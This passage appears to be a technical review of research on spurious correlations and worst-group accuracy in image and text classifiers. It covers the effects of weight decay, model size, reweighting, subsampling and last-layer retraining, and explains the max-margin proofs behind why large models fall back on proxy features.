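$$\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda\,\lVert m \odot \nabla_x f(x)\rVert_2^2 + \beta\,\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

Here m is the mask, $\nabla_x f$ measures how much the output changes with each pixel, ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel, and β is the strength of the L2 penalty. With this method, worst-group accuracy on Decoy MNIST rose from 22% to 85%.

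Ghitu and colleagues then tested how many of the training images need masks, and were surprised to find that the number hardly mattered for any method that used weight decay. So they varied the share of images with masks and the amount of weight decay together. On Decoy MNIST, worst-group accuracy for four of the methods did not change as the share of masks fell, but raising or lowering weight decay from its tuned value quickly reduced it. They concluded that in much of the earlier work on such methods, weight decay may have been controlling the reliance on the proxy, or was at least indispensable. The exception was a method of their own that bounds the network's sensitivity to the marked pixels more tightly. It worked equally well without weight decay and failed only when there were no masks.

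On a harder dataset of skin photographs with colored patches, accuracy did fall slightly as masks became scarcer. Ghitu and colleagues say that weight decay plays a huge role there too, because some methods' accuracy varied little with either weight decay or the availability of masks. If anything, this is evidence that the exact value of weight decay did not matter for those methods. They show the sweeps as heat maps without numbers, so the size of the effects is hard to check.

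On Decoy MNIST, the L2 penalty reduced reliance on the proxy with little or no help from labels, whereas under ERM on Waterbirds it increased that reliance. The most likely explanation is the size of the proxy in the images. In Decoy MNIST the proxy is a patch of a few pixels, so a network that relies on it needs large weights on those pixels. A network that relies on the digit can spread smaller weights over many pixels, so the penalty favors it. In Waterbirds the proxy is the background, which fills most of the picture, so relying on the proxy takes smaller weights.

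## Experiments that vary the size of the model

A strong penalty can keep a network from fitting all its training data, and so can having too few parameters. In their 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues kept the penalty weak or absent and varied the number of parameters to see whether size alone would raise worst-group error. Most of their runs used reweighting. The results below are error rates.

### Larger models under reweighting

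On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet10, a smaller version of ResNet50, at widths from 1 to 96. Width sets the number of channels in each layer, and the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width. They kept λ at the default 0.0001 and trained for 50 epochs. Because the error on small groups varied a lot from epoch to epoch, they averaged it over the last ten.

On Waterbirds they used a much simpler model. A pretrained ResNet18, which they did not train any further, turned each photograph into a list of numbers x. They multiplied x by a random matrix W with m rows, set the negative results to zero, and fitted a logistic regression to the m numbers that came out:

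$$\text{score}(x) = \beta \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx), \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{m \times d}$$

W stays fixed, so training adjusts only the m weights in β, one for each random feature. Sagawa and colleagues varied m from 1 to 10,000, so their largest model had about twice as many trained weights as training images.

| Dataset | Best small model | Its worst-group training error | Its worst-group test error | Worst-group test error of models with a perfect fit |
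|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error, by contrast, fell as the models grew. The large models did worst on blond men and on waterbirds on land, the smallest group in each dataset, even though they had classified every training example in those groups correctly. The small models misclassified some training examples, but their error rates were only 9 to 13 points higher on new photographs.

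A large model could in principle make the same predictions as the small one, except that it also memorizes the training examples the small one gets wrong. It would then fit the training data perfectly and have a low worst-group error. A large model therefore doesn't have to use the proxy, but training led to a solution that does.

Sagawa and colleagues repeated the experiments with ERM. The worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA at every width and about 44% on Waterbirds, while average error fell to 4.6% on CelebA at width 96 and to 4.2% on Waterbirds at 6,000 random features. The best of the large reweighted models did little better on Waterbirds, with a worst-group error of 42.4%. Large reweighted models were therefore not much worse than ERM models, but they lost the advantage that reweighting gave small ones. This is in line with Byrd and Lipton's finding that weights on the loss lose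 their effect once a network fits all its training data.

### Synthetic data with two dials

To find out what makes size harmful, Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset in which they controlled the proxy. It has 3,000 training points, each with a label y and a spurious attribute a, both either 1 or −1. In 90% of the points a equals y. Each point consists of 100 core numbers and 100 spurious numbers, drawn from bell curves:

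$$x_{\text{core}} \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mathbf{1},\, \sigma^2_{\text{core}} I), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \mid a \sim \mathcal{N}(a\mathbf{1},\, \sigma^2_{\text{spu}} I)$$

By default, the core features are very noisy (variance 100) and the spurious features are not (variance 1). The model is again logistic regression on random features. The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit the training data perfectly. As the model grew further, the error levelled off at around 55%.

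The two dials are the majority fraction, which is the share of points where a equals y, and the ratio of the two variances:

$$r_{\text{s:c}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{core}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}}$$

A high ratio means that the spurious features predict the spurious attribute a more reliably than the core features predict the label y. Increasing model size raised worst-group error only when both this ratio and the majority fraction were high enough. With balanced groups (a majority fraction of 50%), large models had lower worst-group error than any small model. The same happened when Sagawa and colleagues centred the spurious features on zero regardless of a, so that they were no longer a proxy for it. When they varied the ratio, small models did better than large ones only at ratios of about 1 or more.

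Their explanation is that training favors solutions that memorize few examples. A rough count of the examples each rule gets wrong illustrates this. Averaging the 100 core numbers estimates y with a standard deviation of 1, so a rule that uses only the core feature mislabels about 16% of the 3,000 points, or 476. Averaging the spurious numbers estimates a almost without error, so the proxy rule mislabels only the 300 exceptions. A model that has to fit every point can therefore memorize fewer of them if it uses the proxy instead of the core feature.

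With balanced groups, the proxy rule mislabels 1,500 points and the core rule still mislabels 476, so the core feature is cheaper. At the default noise levels, the two costs are equal when the majority fraction is about 84%. If the majority fraction stays at 90% and the spurious noise rises, they are equal when the ratio is about 2, which is not far from the value of 1 in the experiments. A trained model can mix the two features, so the count is only a guide. (The next section covers the proof that Sagawa and colleagues give for a related linear model.)

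The explanation is harder to apply to photographs. In the synthetic data the core feature is noisy, so even the best rule based on it makes mistakes. A photograph of a gull is less ambiguous, since a person can recognize the bird in front of any background. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that a fully accurate rule based on the core feature might exist but be more complex, for example by needing larger weights, so training would avoid it. They leave this case for future work.

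### Subsampling

If the number of examples to memorize decides which rule a large model uses, then removing majority examples should help. Subsampling randomly removes images from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. This leaves 5,548 of 162,770 images (3.4%) on CelebA and 224 of 4,795 (4.6%) on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues trained on the remaining images with the ordinary average loss.

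Subsampling reversed the effect of size. On all three datasets, both average and worst-group error fell as the models grew. On CelebA, a large subsampled model had a worst-group error of 15.1%, against 25.6% for the best reweighted model, which was a small one. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. If blond men were the worst group in both cases, the large model made about 19 fewer mistakes on the 180 blond men in the test set.

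Reweighting and subsampling both balance the groups, and they should have similar effects on a model too small to fit the training data perfectly. The synthetic data shows why they differ on a large model. Reweighting keeps all 3,000 training points, and a perfect fit must include every one, whatever its weight. A model that uses the proxy rule still has to memorize only 300 of them. Subsampling keeps 600 points, half of them exceptions to the proxy rule, so a model that uses the proxy rule still has to memorize 300 points, while one that uses the core rule has to memorize about 95.

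Subsampling's average error of 11.1% is slightly below the small reweighted model's 11.3%, but more than double the 4.6% of the widest network trained with ERM on all the data. Sagawa and colleagues described a tension between using a large model and using all the data, since each lowers average error but their best worst-group results came from using only one of them.

### Size and penalty together

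Sagawa and colleagues also checked how the effect of size depends on the L2 penalty. They first fixed the size at 10,000 random features and varied λ from 10⁻⁹ to 100, on Waterbirds and the synthetic data. This isolates the effect of λ better than the ResNet50 experiments in the previous section, where the learning rate changed along with λ. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty has a single best solution, and they ran the solver to convergence, so only λ differed between runs.

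Under ERM, worst-group error was poor at every value of the L2 penalty λ. Subsampled models did reasonably well at most values. Only the reweighted models depended heavily on λ, and their worst-group error was lowest at a strong penalty that prevented a perfect fit. Average error rose with λ and was lowest with almost no penalty, so tuning λ on average error would lead to nearly the worst setting for worst-group error.

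The second test varied both model size and the L2 penalty (λ = 10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁶, 0.001, 0.1 and 10) on the same two datasets. For reweighted models, the worst-group error levelled off as size increased, and a stronger penalty lowered that level up to a point. At λ = 10 the large models did better than the small ones, so a strong enough penalty made increasing the size helpful instead of harmful. The penalty made little difference to models too small to fit the training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues warned that the curves for different penalties might still converge at sizes larger than those they tested.

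On CelebA they compared only λ = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, because each λ would have needed its own learning rate. They used a learning rate of 0.01 with the weaker penalty and 0.0001 with the stronger one. The stronger penalty lowered the worst-group error of the large reweighted networks, but a small network still had the lowest error. So a strong penalty reduced the harm from size but did not remove it in the only one of these experiments that trained a whole network. Testing one strong penalty gives weak evidence either way, since on the other two datasets the benefit from size was clearest at λ = 10.

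The comparison with the logistic regression is also limited, because the same λ can have quite different effects in the two models. The penalty acts on every trainable weight in the logistic regression, but in a ResNet, batch normalization weakens its effect on most layers before the last.

### Larger networks without group weights

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. Across all their experiments, larger networks had the same or lower worst-group error. They trained every model with ERM because they were interested in the common case where the groups are unlabelled.

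Their experiments were broader than those of the 2020 paper. They varied the depth of ResNets (from 18 to 152 layers) and of VGG, an older family of image networks, and the width of ResNet18 and MobileNet. For MultiNLI they varied the depth and width of BERT. They trained ResNets and BERTs from pretrained and random weights, and reshuffled the data splits to get error bars. Besides the usual three datasets, they used a second CelebA task, in which the network detects lipstick and the proxy is earrings.

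Larger pretrained networks had lower worst-group error on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, going from a pretrained ResNet18 to a pretrained ResNet152 reduced the error by about 18%. The size of the pretrained network made no significant difference on the two CelebA tasks. For networks trained from random weights, size made almost no difference on any dataset.

Most of the disagreement comes from a difference in training method. Under ERM, Sagawa and colleagues also found that size did not matter much, because the worst-group error was high at every size. Increasing model size did harm when they reweighted the groups, which Pham and colleagues did not do. Pham and colleagues describe their results as complementary. When they repeated the earlier width and random-feature experiments with ERM, they got consistent results, with a worst-group error of around 50% for large models on Waterbirds.

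The range of sizes matters too. In the 2020 paper, the harm came from making models large enough to fit all their training data. Pham and colleagues chose settings that would bring their networks to or near 100% training accuracy, so they mostly compared large networks with even larger ones. On the synthetic data, worst-group error was also flat in that range, at around 55%.

Their results don't show how model size affects accuracy under strong penalties, because they used λ = 0.0001 or less for the image networks and 0.01 for BERT, and never varied it along with size. Their gains from size are also much smaller than the gains from group labels. In their comparison, ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% on Waterbirds and 58.4% on CelebA, against 84.6% and 88.3% for the earlier group DRO runs, which used a strong penalty or early stopping. They recommend larger pretrained models to people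 without group labels and group DRO to people who have them.

#### A theory in which size helps

Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, gave a mathematical argument on the side of larger models. They studied random-feature models that predict a number instead of a class, trained with ERM on a majority group and a minority group:

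$$y = \beta_1^\top x + \varepsilon \ \text{(majority)}, \qquad y = \beta_0^\top x + \varepsilon \ \text{(minority)}$$

Each group has its own rule for turning x into y, with random noise ε. Among all models that fit the training data perfectly, they took the one with the smallest weights. They showed that, in the limit where the numbers of examples, input dimensions and random features grow in proportion, increasing the size of the model beyond the point where it fits the training data perfectly always improves its predictions for the minority.

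This setting has no proxy in the sense used here. The inputs of the two groups come from the same distribution, so x contains nothing like the visible backgrounds in Waterbirds, and a model can't tell which group an example belongs to.

The choice of model also affects the answer. Maity and colleagues first analyzed plain linear regression and found that, when there was little noise, larger models predicted worse for the minority. They called this unsatisfactory because it did not match experiments with neural networks, and moved on to random features. That is a reasonable way to choose a model of deep learning, but it means that the theorem agrees with the experiments partly because the model was chosen to match them. Sagawa and colleagues also used random features, but with different data (Waterbirds) and a reweighted loss, and found that larger models did worse for the minority. The two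 papers agree that subsampling the majority improves predictions for the minority in large models, which Maity and colleagues proved.

### Pretraining and class balance

Pham and colleagues saw gains from size only in pretrained networks. In the 2020 paper, the network that size hurt most was a ResNet10 trained from scratch, so it had to learn what hair looks like from the same photographs it learned the proxy from. A pretrained network starts with features that may already separate the core feature from the proxy, and a larger one may start with better features. That would explain why size helped on Waterbirds, but not why it didn't help on CelebA.

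In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained networks in six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, a newer image network, and five sizes of BERT. The networks ranged from 3.4 million to 101 million parameters across the two families. They trained without early stopping until the loss was close to zero, with three random seeds. They used Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In CivilComments, the network has to detect toxic online comments, and the proxy is whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion or a gender.

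LaBonte and colleagues mainly varied class balancing, which evens out the classes but not the groups. They tried discarding examples from the larger class, sampling the smaller class more often, weighting the smaller class's loss more heavily, and combining discarding with sampling. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1 in the Waterbirds training set, and non-blond people outnumber blond people by 5.7 to 1 in CelebA. Correcting these imbalances requires only the class labels that any classifier needs.

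With a suitable balancing method, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy. The gain was up to 12 points for models that fitted all their training data and up to 40 for models that did not. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, larger models did no better or did worse, especially on CivilComments. Which method is suitable depends on the dataset. On Waterbirds, discarding landbirds until the classes are the same size cuts the number of landbirds on water, already a rare group, from about 180 to about 56. On CelebA, the same method keeps all the blond men and makes them a larger share of the data.

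Worst-group accuracy did not change consistently with size once models fit the training data perfectly. On Waterbirds and CelebA it kept rising well past that point, but on CivilComments it fell slightly. BERT did not fit MultiNLI perfectly at any size, and larger models had much higher worst-group accuracy there. LaBonte and colleagues don't know why the datasets differ. They mention the ratio of spurious to core information from the 2020 paper as a possible reason but did not test it.

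They also reran the ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues with class balancing added. On Waterbirds, increasing model size then helped much more. On CelebA, balancing raised accuracy at every size but did not change the trend with size. ConvNeXt-V2, however, improved with size on CelebA. So the architecture matters as well as the balancing, and results from one family of networks may not hold for another.

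LaBonte and colleagues mistakenly describe the 2020 result as a harm from width under ERM with unbalanced classes. The harm appeared under group reweighting, and the ERM error was high at every width. This mistake makes the two sets of results look more contradictory than they are. LaBonte and colleagues' experiments do challenge the 2020 paper by showing that pretrained networks that fit every training example can still improve with size, so a perfect fit does not by itself make larger models worse for the exceptions.

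### Is the problem in the last layer?

Menon, Rawat and Kumar, in *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation*, asked where in a large network the reliance on the proxy arises. A classifier's earlier layers turn an image into features, and its final layer turns those features into a score for each label. If ERM produces good features but the final layer uses them badly, it should be possible to repair a large network without retraining most of it.

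They tried two repairs on networks trained with ERM. The first freezes the features and retrains the final layer, for example on a subsampled dataset. The second leaves the network alone and changes the score that an image needs for a given label. Instead of one threshold for everybody, it uses a separate one for each value of the spurious attribute:

$$\text{predict "blond" if } f(x) > t_{a(x)}$$

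Suppose the network's score for "blond" is about 3 points lower for men than for women with the same hair. Lowering the threshold for men by 3 corrects for this. Menon and colleagues found that the scores did shift consistently between groups, and they chose the thresholds on validation data. Unlike reweighting and group DRO, this correction requires knowing or predicting the attribute of each new image, because the threshold depends on it.

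Menon and colleagues report that both repairs were competitive with methods that change the training. After the repairs, larger networks could have a lower worst-group error than smaller ones. If so, increasing a network's size doesn't damage its features in these settings, and the harm in the 2020 experiments comes largely from how the final layer uses them.

The Waterbirds experiment in the 2020 paper supports the same conclusion. It used features from a frozen ResNet18 and trained only the weights that combined them. The whole rise in worst-group error, from 26.6% to at least 42.4%, therefore came from the final layer, even though the features could support a much better classifier. This might also explain how an L2 penalty can help networks with batch normalization, because the penalty restricts their final layer most directly.

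Retraining the last layer has since become a standard method. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) describes a family of techniques that reinitialize the final layer after ERM and train it on held-out data, which is useful because the network has not memorized it.

### Vision-language models

Much larger models can now classify images without training on the task. A vision-language model learns from pairs of images and captions, and it can classify a photograph by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair". *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 of these models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters.

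They measured average accuracy on ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 object categories, and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars. In UrbanCars, the model has to tell city cars from country cars, and two proxies usually match the type of car: the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The correlations below are rank correlations, where 1 means that the larger model always does better and 0 means no relationship.

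| | ImageNet, average accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change from a larger model, all else equal (points) | +2.63 | −0.56 | −4.22 |
| Comparisons in which the larger model did better | 25 of 26 | at most 10 of 26 | 12 of 26 |

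The last two rows are more informative because they compare models that differ only in size, whereas larger models usually also have more or better training data. Sarridis and colleagues found 11 sets of such models and made 26 comparisons within them. The apparent benefit of size on CelebA vanished. On UrbanCars, the larger model did better in about half of the comparisons, and the average is negative because the losses were bigger than the gains. The −4.22 is therefore not evidence that size reliably does harm.

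The training data mattered more. Models trained on one filtered dataset of about 2 billion pairs averaged 78.7% accuracy on the worst UrbanCars group, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to filtering alone, but the two averages may cover different architectures, so some of the gap may come from the models.

These results don't test the explanation from the 2020 paper, because the models never trained on the CelebA or UrbanCars task and so had no labelled exceptions to memorize and no group weights. Any reliance on a proxy came from the captions and images they learned from. *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (2026) tested whether vision-language models read a software diagram or rely on what they already know about the things it names. On one version of the task, larger models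 did better in the Qwen3 family and worse in InternVL3.5. On a harder version, most of the larger open models did worse than the smallest.

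## Proofs that the smallest-norm fit can be the proxy rule

The number of examples that a model has to memorize explained the results on synthetic data, but the training loss has no term for memorization, so training must avoid it for some other reason. Sagawa and colleagues found that the reason is the size of the weights. They proved that memorizing an example in a linear model takes a definite amount of weight. The perfect fit with the smallest weights can therefore be the proxy rule plus a few memorized exceptions.

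### Why training ends at small weights

A linear classifier with weights w computes the weighted sum w·x of the numbers in an example x and predicts the label, 1 or −1, from the sum's sign. The example's margin is this sum times the true label y. It is positive if the prediction is right and grows with the distance from the decision boundary. The training data are separable if some choice of weights fits them perfectly, giving every example a positive margin.

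Doubling the weights doubles every margin without changing any prediction, so comparing the size of two classifiers makes sense only at a fixed margin. The minimum-norm classifier is the smallest one whose margins are all at least 1:

$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \lVert w\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1 \ \text{ for every example } i$$

Rescaled to length 1, it is also the classifier whose smallest margin is as large as possible, hence its other name, the max-margin classifier.

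*Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, by Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, proved that logistic regression with an L2 penalty approaches the maximum-margin classifier as λ shrinks to zero. The logistic loss on an example with a large margin m is close to e⁻ᵐ, and a shrinking penalty lets the weights grow. For example, if two classifiers with weight vectors of length 1 have smallest margins of 1.0 and 0.9 on 3,000 examples, and both are scaled up by 100, the first has a total loss of at most 3,000 × e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁴⁰. The second has a loss of about e⁻⁹⁰, or 8.2 × 10⁻⁴⁰, on its worst example alone. At large enough scales, the classifier with the larger smallest margin always has the lower loss. Fixed group weights only multiply these losses by constants, and further scaling outweighs those constants, so ERM and reweighting have the same limit. A loss that falls more slowly, such as 1/m, does not guarantee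 this result.

Gradient descent heads for the same classifier with no penalty at all. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t)$$

where ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. Examples with large margins soon have almost no gradient, so only those nearest the boundary keep moving the weights, and these examples determine the max-margin classifier.

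Training approaches the limit very slowly. After t steps, the distance to it shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, so halving the distance takes roughly the square of the number of steps. A run of 11,000 steps, like those on Waterbirds, would need about 120 million steps to halve it. A network that stops training when its loss is tiny may therefore still be far from the limit. Soudry and colleagues also note that using Adam changes which classifier training approaches, and that a penalty that does not shrink to zero generally does too. Their result and that of Rosset and colleagues therefore describe weak penalties and long training, not the strong penalties that helped on Waterbirds and CelebA.

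Large-margin classifiers have guarantees on their average error on new data like the training set, but a classifier can keep that average low while failing on a small group. Researchers usually consider the max-margin limit beneficial, and the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses it, together with these guarantees, to explain why large models generalize.

### A model with room to memorize

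Sagawa and colleagues needed a setting in which memorization has an exact meaning, so they gave each example one core feature, one spurious feature and N noise features:

$$x_{\text{core}} \mid y \sim \mathcal N(y,\sigma^2_{\text{core}}), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \mid a \sim \mathcal N(a,\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}), \qquad x_{\text{noise}} \sim \mathcal N\!\Big(0,\tfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{N} I_N\Big)$$

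As before, y is the label and a is the spurious attribute, which differs from y only in the exceptions. The noise features contain no information about either, but they identify individual examples, as a patch of glare might identify one photograph of a gull.

When N is very large, the noise vectors of different examples all have a squared length of about σ²_noise and are almost perpendicular to each other. A classifier can therefore add a multiple α of one example's noise vector to its weights. This raises the score of that example by ασ²_noise and leaves all other scores, including those of new examples, almost unchanged. It also adds α²σ²_noise to the squared norm. If the core and spurious features leave an example short of a margin of 1 by an amount m, then memorization has to supply m, and the cost is

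$$\frac{m^2}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

Setting N to zero removes the noise features, and with them any way to memorize.

### Theorem 1

The theorem compares a very large N with N = 0. The conditions for the large model are strict, and the third column shows what they mean for the smallest dataset they allow.

| Quantity | Condition | Smallest allowed dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Share of examples that follow the proxy | at least 1 − 1/2001 | 2,000 for every exception |
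| Number of exceptions | at least 100 | 100 exceptions among 200,100 examples |
| Core noise, σ²_core | at least 1 | the core feature alone errs on at least 16% of examples |
| Spurious noise, σ²_spu | at most 1/(16 log(100 n_maj)) | at most 0.0037 |
| Size of the noise vectors, σ²_noise | at most n_maj/600² | at most 0.56 |

Sagawa and colleagues proved that, once N is large enough, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability, which is worse than random guessing. This holds for both ERM and reweighting, because they lead to the same classifier.

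They proved that a reweighted model with N = 0 has a worst-group error below 1/4. The proof assumes a core noise of 1, a noiseless proxy, the same ratio of 2,000 to 1, and a number of examples that grows without limit. Weighting the groups equally makes the proxy right exactly half of the time, so the best classifier gives it zero weight and gives the core feature a weight of 2/σ²_core. That classifier errs on 16% of examples in every group, and the bound of 1/4 allows for estimation error. The result depends on the group weights as well as the small model size, since an unweighted model would still use the proxy.

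### What each rule costs

The argument for the large model compares the norms of two kinds of perfect fit. Proposition 1 covers classifiers that ignore the core feature. At least one of them has a norm that grows only with the number of exceptions, n_min:

$$\lVert w^{\text{use-spu}}\rVert_2^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

Proposition 2 covers classifiers that ignore the spurious feature. The norm of each of them grows with the whole dataset:

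$$\lVert w^{\text{use-core}}\rVert_2^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

The γs are positive constants. To prove Proposition 1, Sagawa and colleagues constructed a classifier with a proxy weight of 1.3125. With so little noise in the proxy, this weight gives every ordinary example a margin of at least 1.05. It also gives the exceptions margins as low as −1.575, so memorization has to add about 2.6 to the margin of each, which adds about 6.8/σ²_noise per exception to the squared norm. For Proposition 2, about 16% of examples have a core value on the wrong side of zero when σ²_core is 1. No positive weight on the core feature can help them, so the classifier has to memorize them, whichever group they belong to.

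These two cases leave out classifiers that use both features, and the full proof has to deal with those. Its steps are easiest to follow with the core noise set to 1:

1. The minimum-norm classifier can't cost more than the constructed proxy classifier. With 2,000 ordinary examples for each exception, that budget is enough to memorize heavily at most 0.5% of the ordinary examples.
2. The core and spurious features must therefore give almost every ordinary example most of its margin. The core feature is noisy, so this is only possible if the spurious weight is at least about 1.5 times the core weight.
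3. On an exception, the two features pull in opposite directions. The average score is on the wrong side by at least half the core weight, while the noise in the score has a standard deviation of one core weight. A new exception gets the wrong label about 69% of the time, which is where the bound of 2/3 comes from.

### Where the balance tips

Exceptions make up 5% of Waterbirds, a hundred times the share that Theorem 1 allows. A rougher calculation, not from the paper, estimates the share at which the proxy rule stops having the smaller norm. It uses the same model with a noiseless proxy and a core noise of 1, and ignores the squares of the core and spurious weights, which are tiny compared with the squared norm needed to memorize hundreds of examples. Let p be the share of exceptions, and let squared norms be measured per training example in units of 1/σ²_noise.

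Suppose first that the classifier uses only the proxy, with weight u. Ordinary examples have a margin of u and fall short by 1 − u, while exceptions have a margin of −u and fall short by 1 + u. The average cost is (1 − p)(1 − u)² + p(1 + u)², which is lowest at u = 1 − 2p:

$$(1-p)(2p)^2 + p(2-2p)^2 = 4p(1-p)$$

Now suppose that it uses only the core feature, with weight v. The margin is v(1 + z), where z is a standard normal draw, and the average cost is

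$$\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\,1-v-vz)^2\big] = \big((1-v)^2+v^2\big)\,\Phi(r) + v(1-v)\,\varphi(r), \qquad r=\frac{1-v}{v}$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the normal curve and φ is its height. The cost is lowest near v = 0.675, where r is 0.481 and the formula gives 0.561 × 0.685 + 0.219 × 0.355 = 0.462. Moving v to 0.65 or 0.70 raises it only to 0.463. The share of exceptions does not matter, because the core feature works equally well in every group.

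The two classifiers have equal squared norms when 4p(1 − p) = 0.462, which gives p = 13.3%. Below that share, the proxy-only classifier has the smaller norm. The count of memorized examples in the previous section put the break-even point at about 16%. The estimates differ because the count treats all memorized examples alike, whereas fitting an exception that the proxy scores with the wrong sign can add up to four times as much to the squared norm as fitting one with a score of zero.

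Subsampling reverses the choice, as it did in the simple count. With 3,000 examples and 10% exceptions, a fit that relies on the proxy has a squared norm of 3,000 × 0.36 = 1,080, and one that relies on the core feature has a squared norm of about 1,390. Subsampling keeps the 300 exceptions and 300 ordinary examples. The proxy is now right half of the time, so its best weight is zero and the classifier has to memorize every example. Each example adds 1 to the squared norm, for a total of 600. The fit that relies on the core feature has a squared norm of about 280. Discarding ordinary examples reduces the squared norm by 80% for the core feature and by 44% for the proxy.

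#### Classifiers that use both features

The true minimum-norm classifier can mix the two features, and the same method gives the best mixture. The table shows each option's norm and its error on new exceptions.

| Share of exceptions | Proxy only | Core only | Best mixture | Worst-group error of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 79% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 58% |
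| 13.3% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 50% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 33% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 16% |

The mixture's norm is never larger than that of either pure rule, so comparing the pure rules doesn't identify the classifier that training approaches. The comparison does give a good estimate of when that classifier fails, since its worst-group error passes 50% at about 13% exceptions, which is also where the pure rules have equal norms. The change is gradual, and at 25% exceptions the mixture still has twice the error of a classifier that uses only the core feature.

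The 10% row can be checked against the synthetic dataset from the previous section, which also has 10% exceptions and, once its 100 core numbers are averaged, a core noise of 1. Large models trained on it levelled off at a worst-group error of around 55%, close to the 58% in that row. Sagawa and colleagues also compared the two settings and found that large models behaved similarly in both.

### How much the proof depends on its assumptions

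The extreme numbers in Theorem 1 seem to matter least. They make the inequalities easy to prove, and the table suggests that the max-margin classifier does worse than chance even when exceptions are far more common than 1 in 2,001. The required number of noise features, N, is more extreme still, because the proof requires the noise vectors of any two examples to overlap by at most σ²_noise/n⁶. The typical overlap is σ²_noise/√N, so N has to be around n¹², or about 4 × 10⁶³ for the smallest allowed dataset. No computer could hold such a model, but the simulations found the same harm with thousands of features.

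The assumption that the proxy is less noisy than the core feature matters much more. If the two were equally noisy, a proxy-only classifier would have to memorize as many ordinary examples as a core-only classifier, plus the exceptions.

For photographs, where the bird is rarely ambiguous, Sagawa and colleagues suggested that an accurate core rule might lose to the proxy because it needs larger weights. A small change to the linear model produces this result. Suppose the core feature is also noiseless, and the proxy takes the values B and −B instead of 1 and −1. A perfect fit through the core feature needs a weight of 1 and no memorization, so its squared norm is 1. A fit through the proxy needs a weight of only 1/B, but memorizing each exception adds 4/σ²_noise to the squared norm. With B = 10, 100 exceptions and σ²_noise = 10,000, the proxy fit's squared norm is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, a twentieth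 of the core fit's.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) proves that the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature if the group that breaks the shortcut is small enough, and the scaling factor B and the number of input dimensions are large enough. The proof again compares norms, using a classifier that combines the shortcut with the noise vectors of the examples that break it. A corollary shows that ordinary logistic regression can prefer the shortcut even when the model is not overparameterized, so shrinking a model until it no longer has more parameters than examples would not reliably prevent this failure.

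Experiments also suggest that a network's reliance on a feature depends on more than how reliably the feature predicts the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separately varies how well a feature predicts the label and how available it is to the network. Some image networks relied on non-core features more than their predictive value justified, and changing the availability of features in naturalistic images changed what the networks relied on. The scale B in the linear example is a crude version of availability.

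### Nonlinear networks

A linear model with a separate noise direction for each example is very different from a ResNet, but real networks do seem to fit exceptions in a similarly isolated way. On CelebA, *FairDropout* (2025) found that it took fewer switched-off neurons to flip the network's prediction on exceptions than on other examples. Switching off those neurons also reduced worst-group training accuracy less than switching off the neurons that mattered most for other groups. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) likewise attributes the fit on exceptions to a small portion of the neurons. These results support the model's picture of memorization, but not its explanation that small weights cause it.

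Recent proofs about nonlinear networks mostly concern the order in which training picks up features, and they don't use norms. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, analyzed a network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on a squared loss. Early on, such a network behaves almost like a linear model. They proved that the contribution of each feature to the output then grows steadily, at rates proportional to

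$$\text{core: } n_c\,\lVert v_c\rVert^2, \qquad\quad \text{spurious: } (n_{c,s}-n_{c',s})\,\lVert v_s\rVert^2$$

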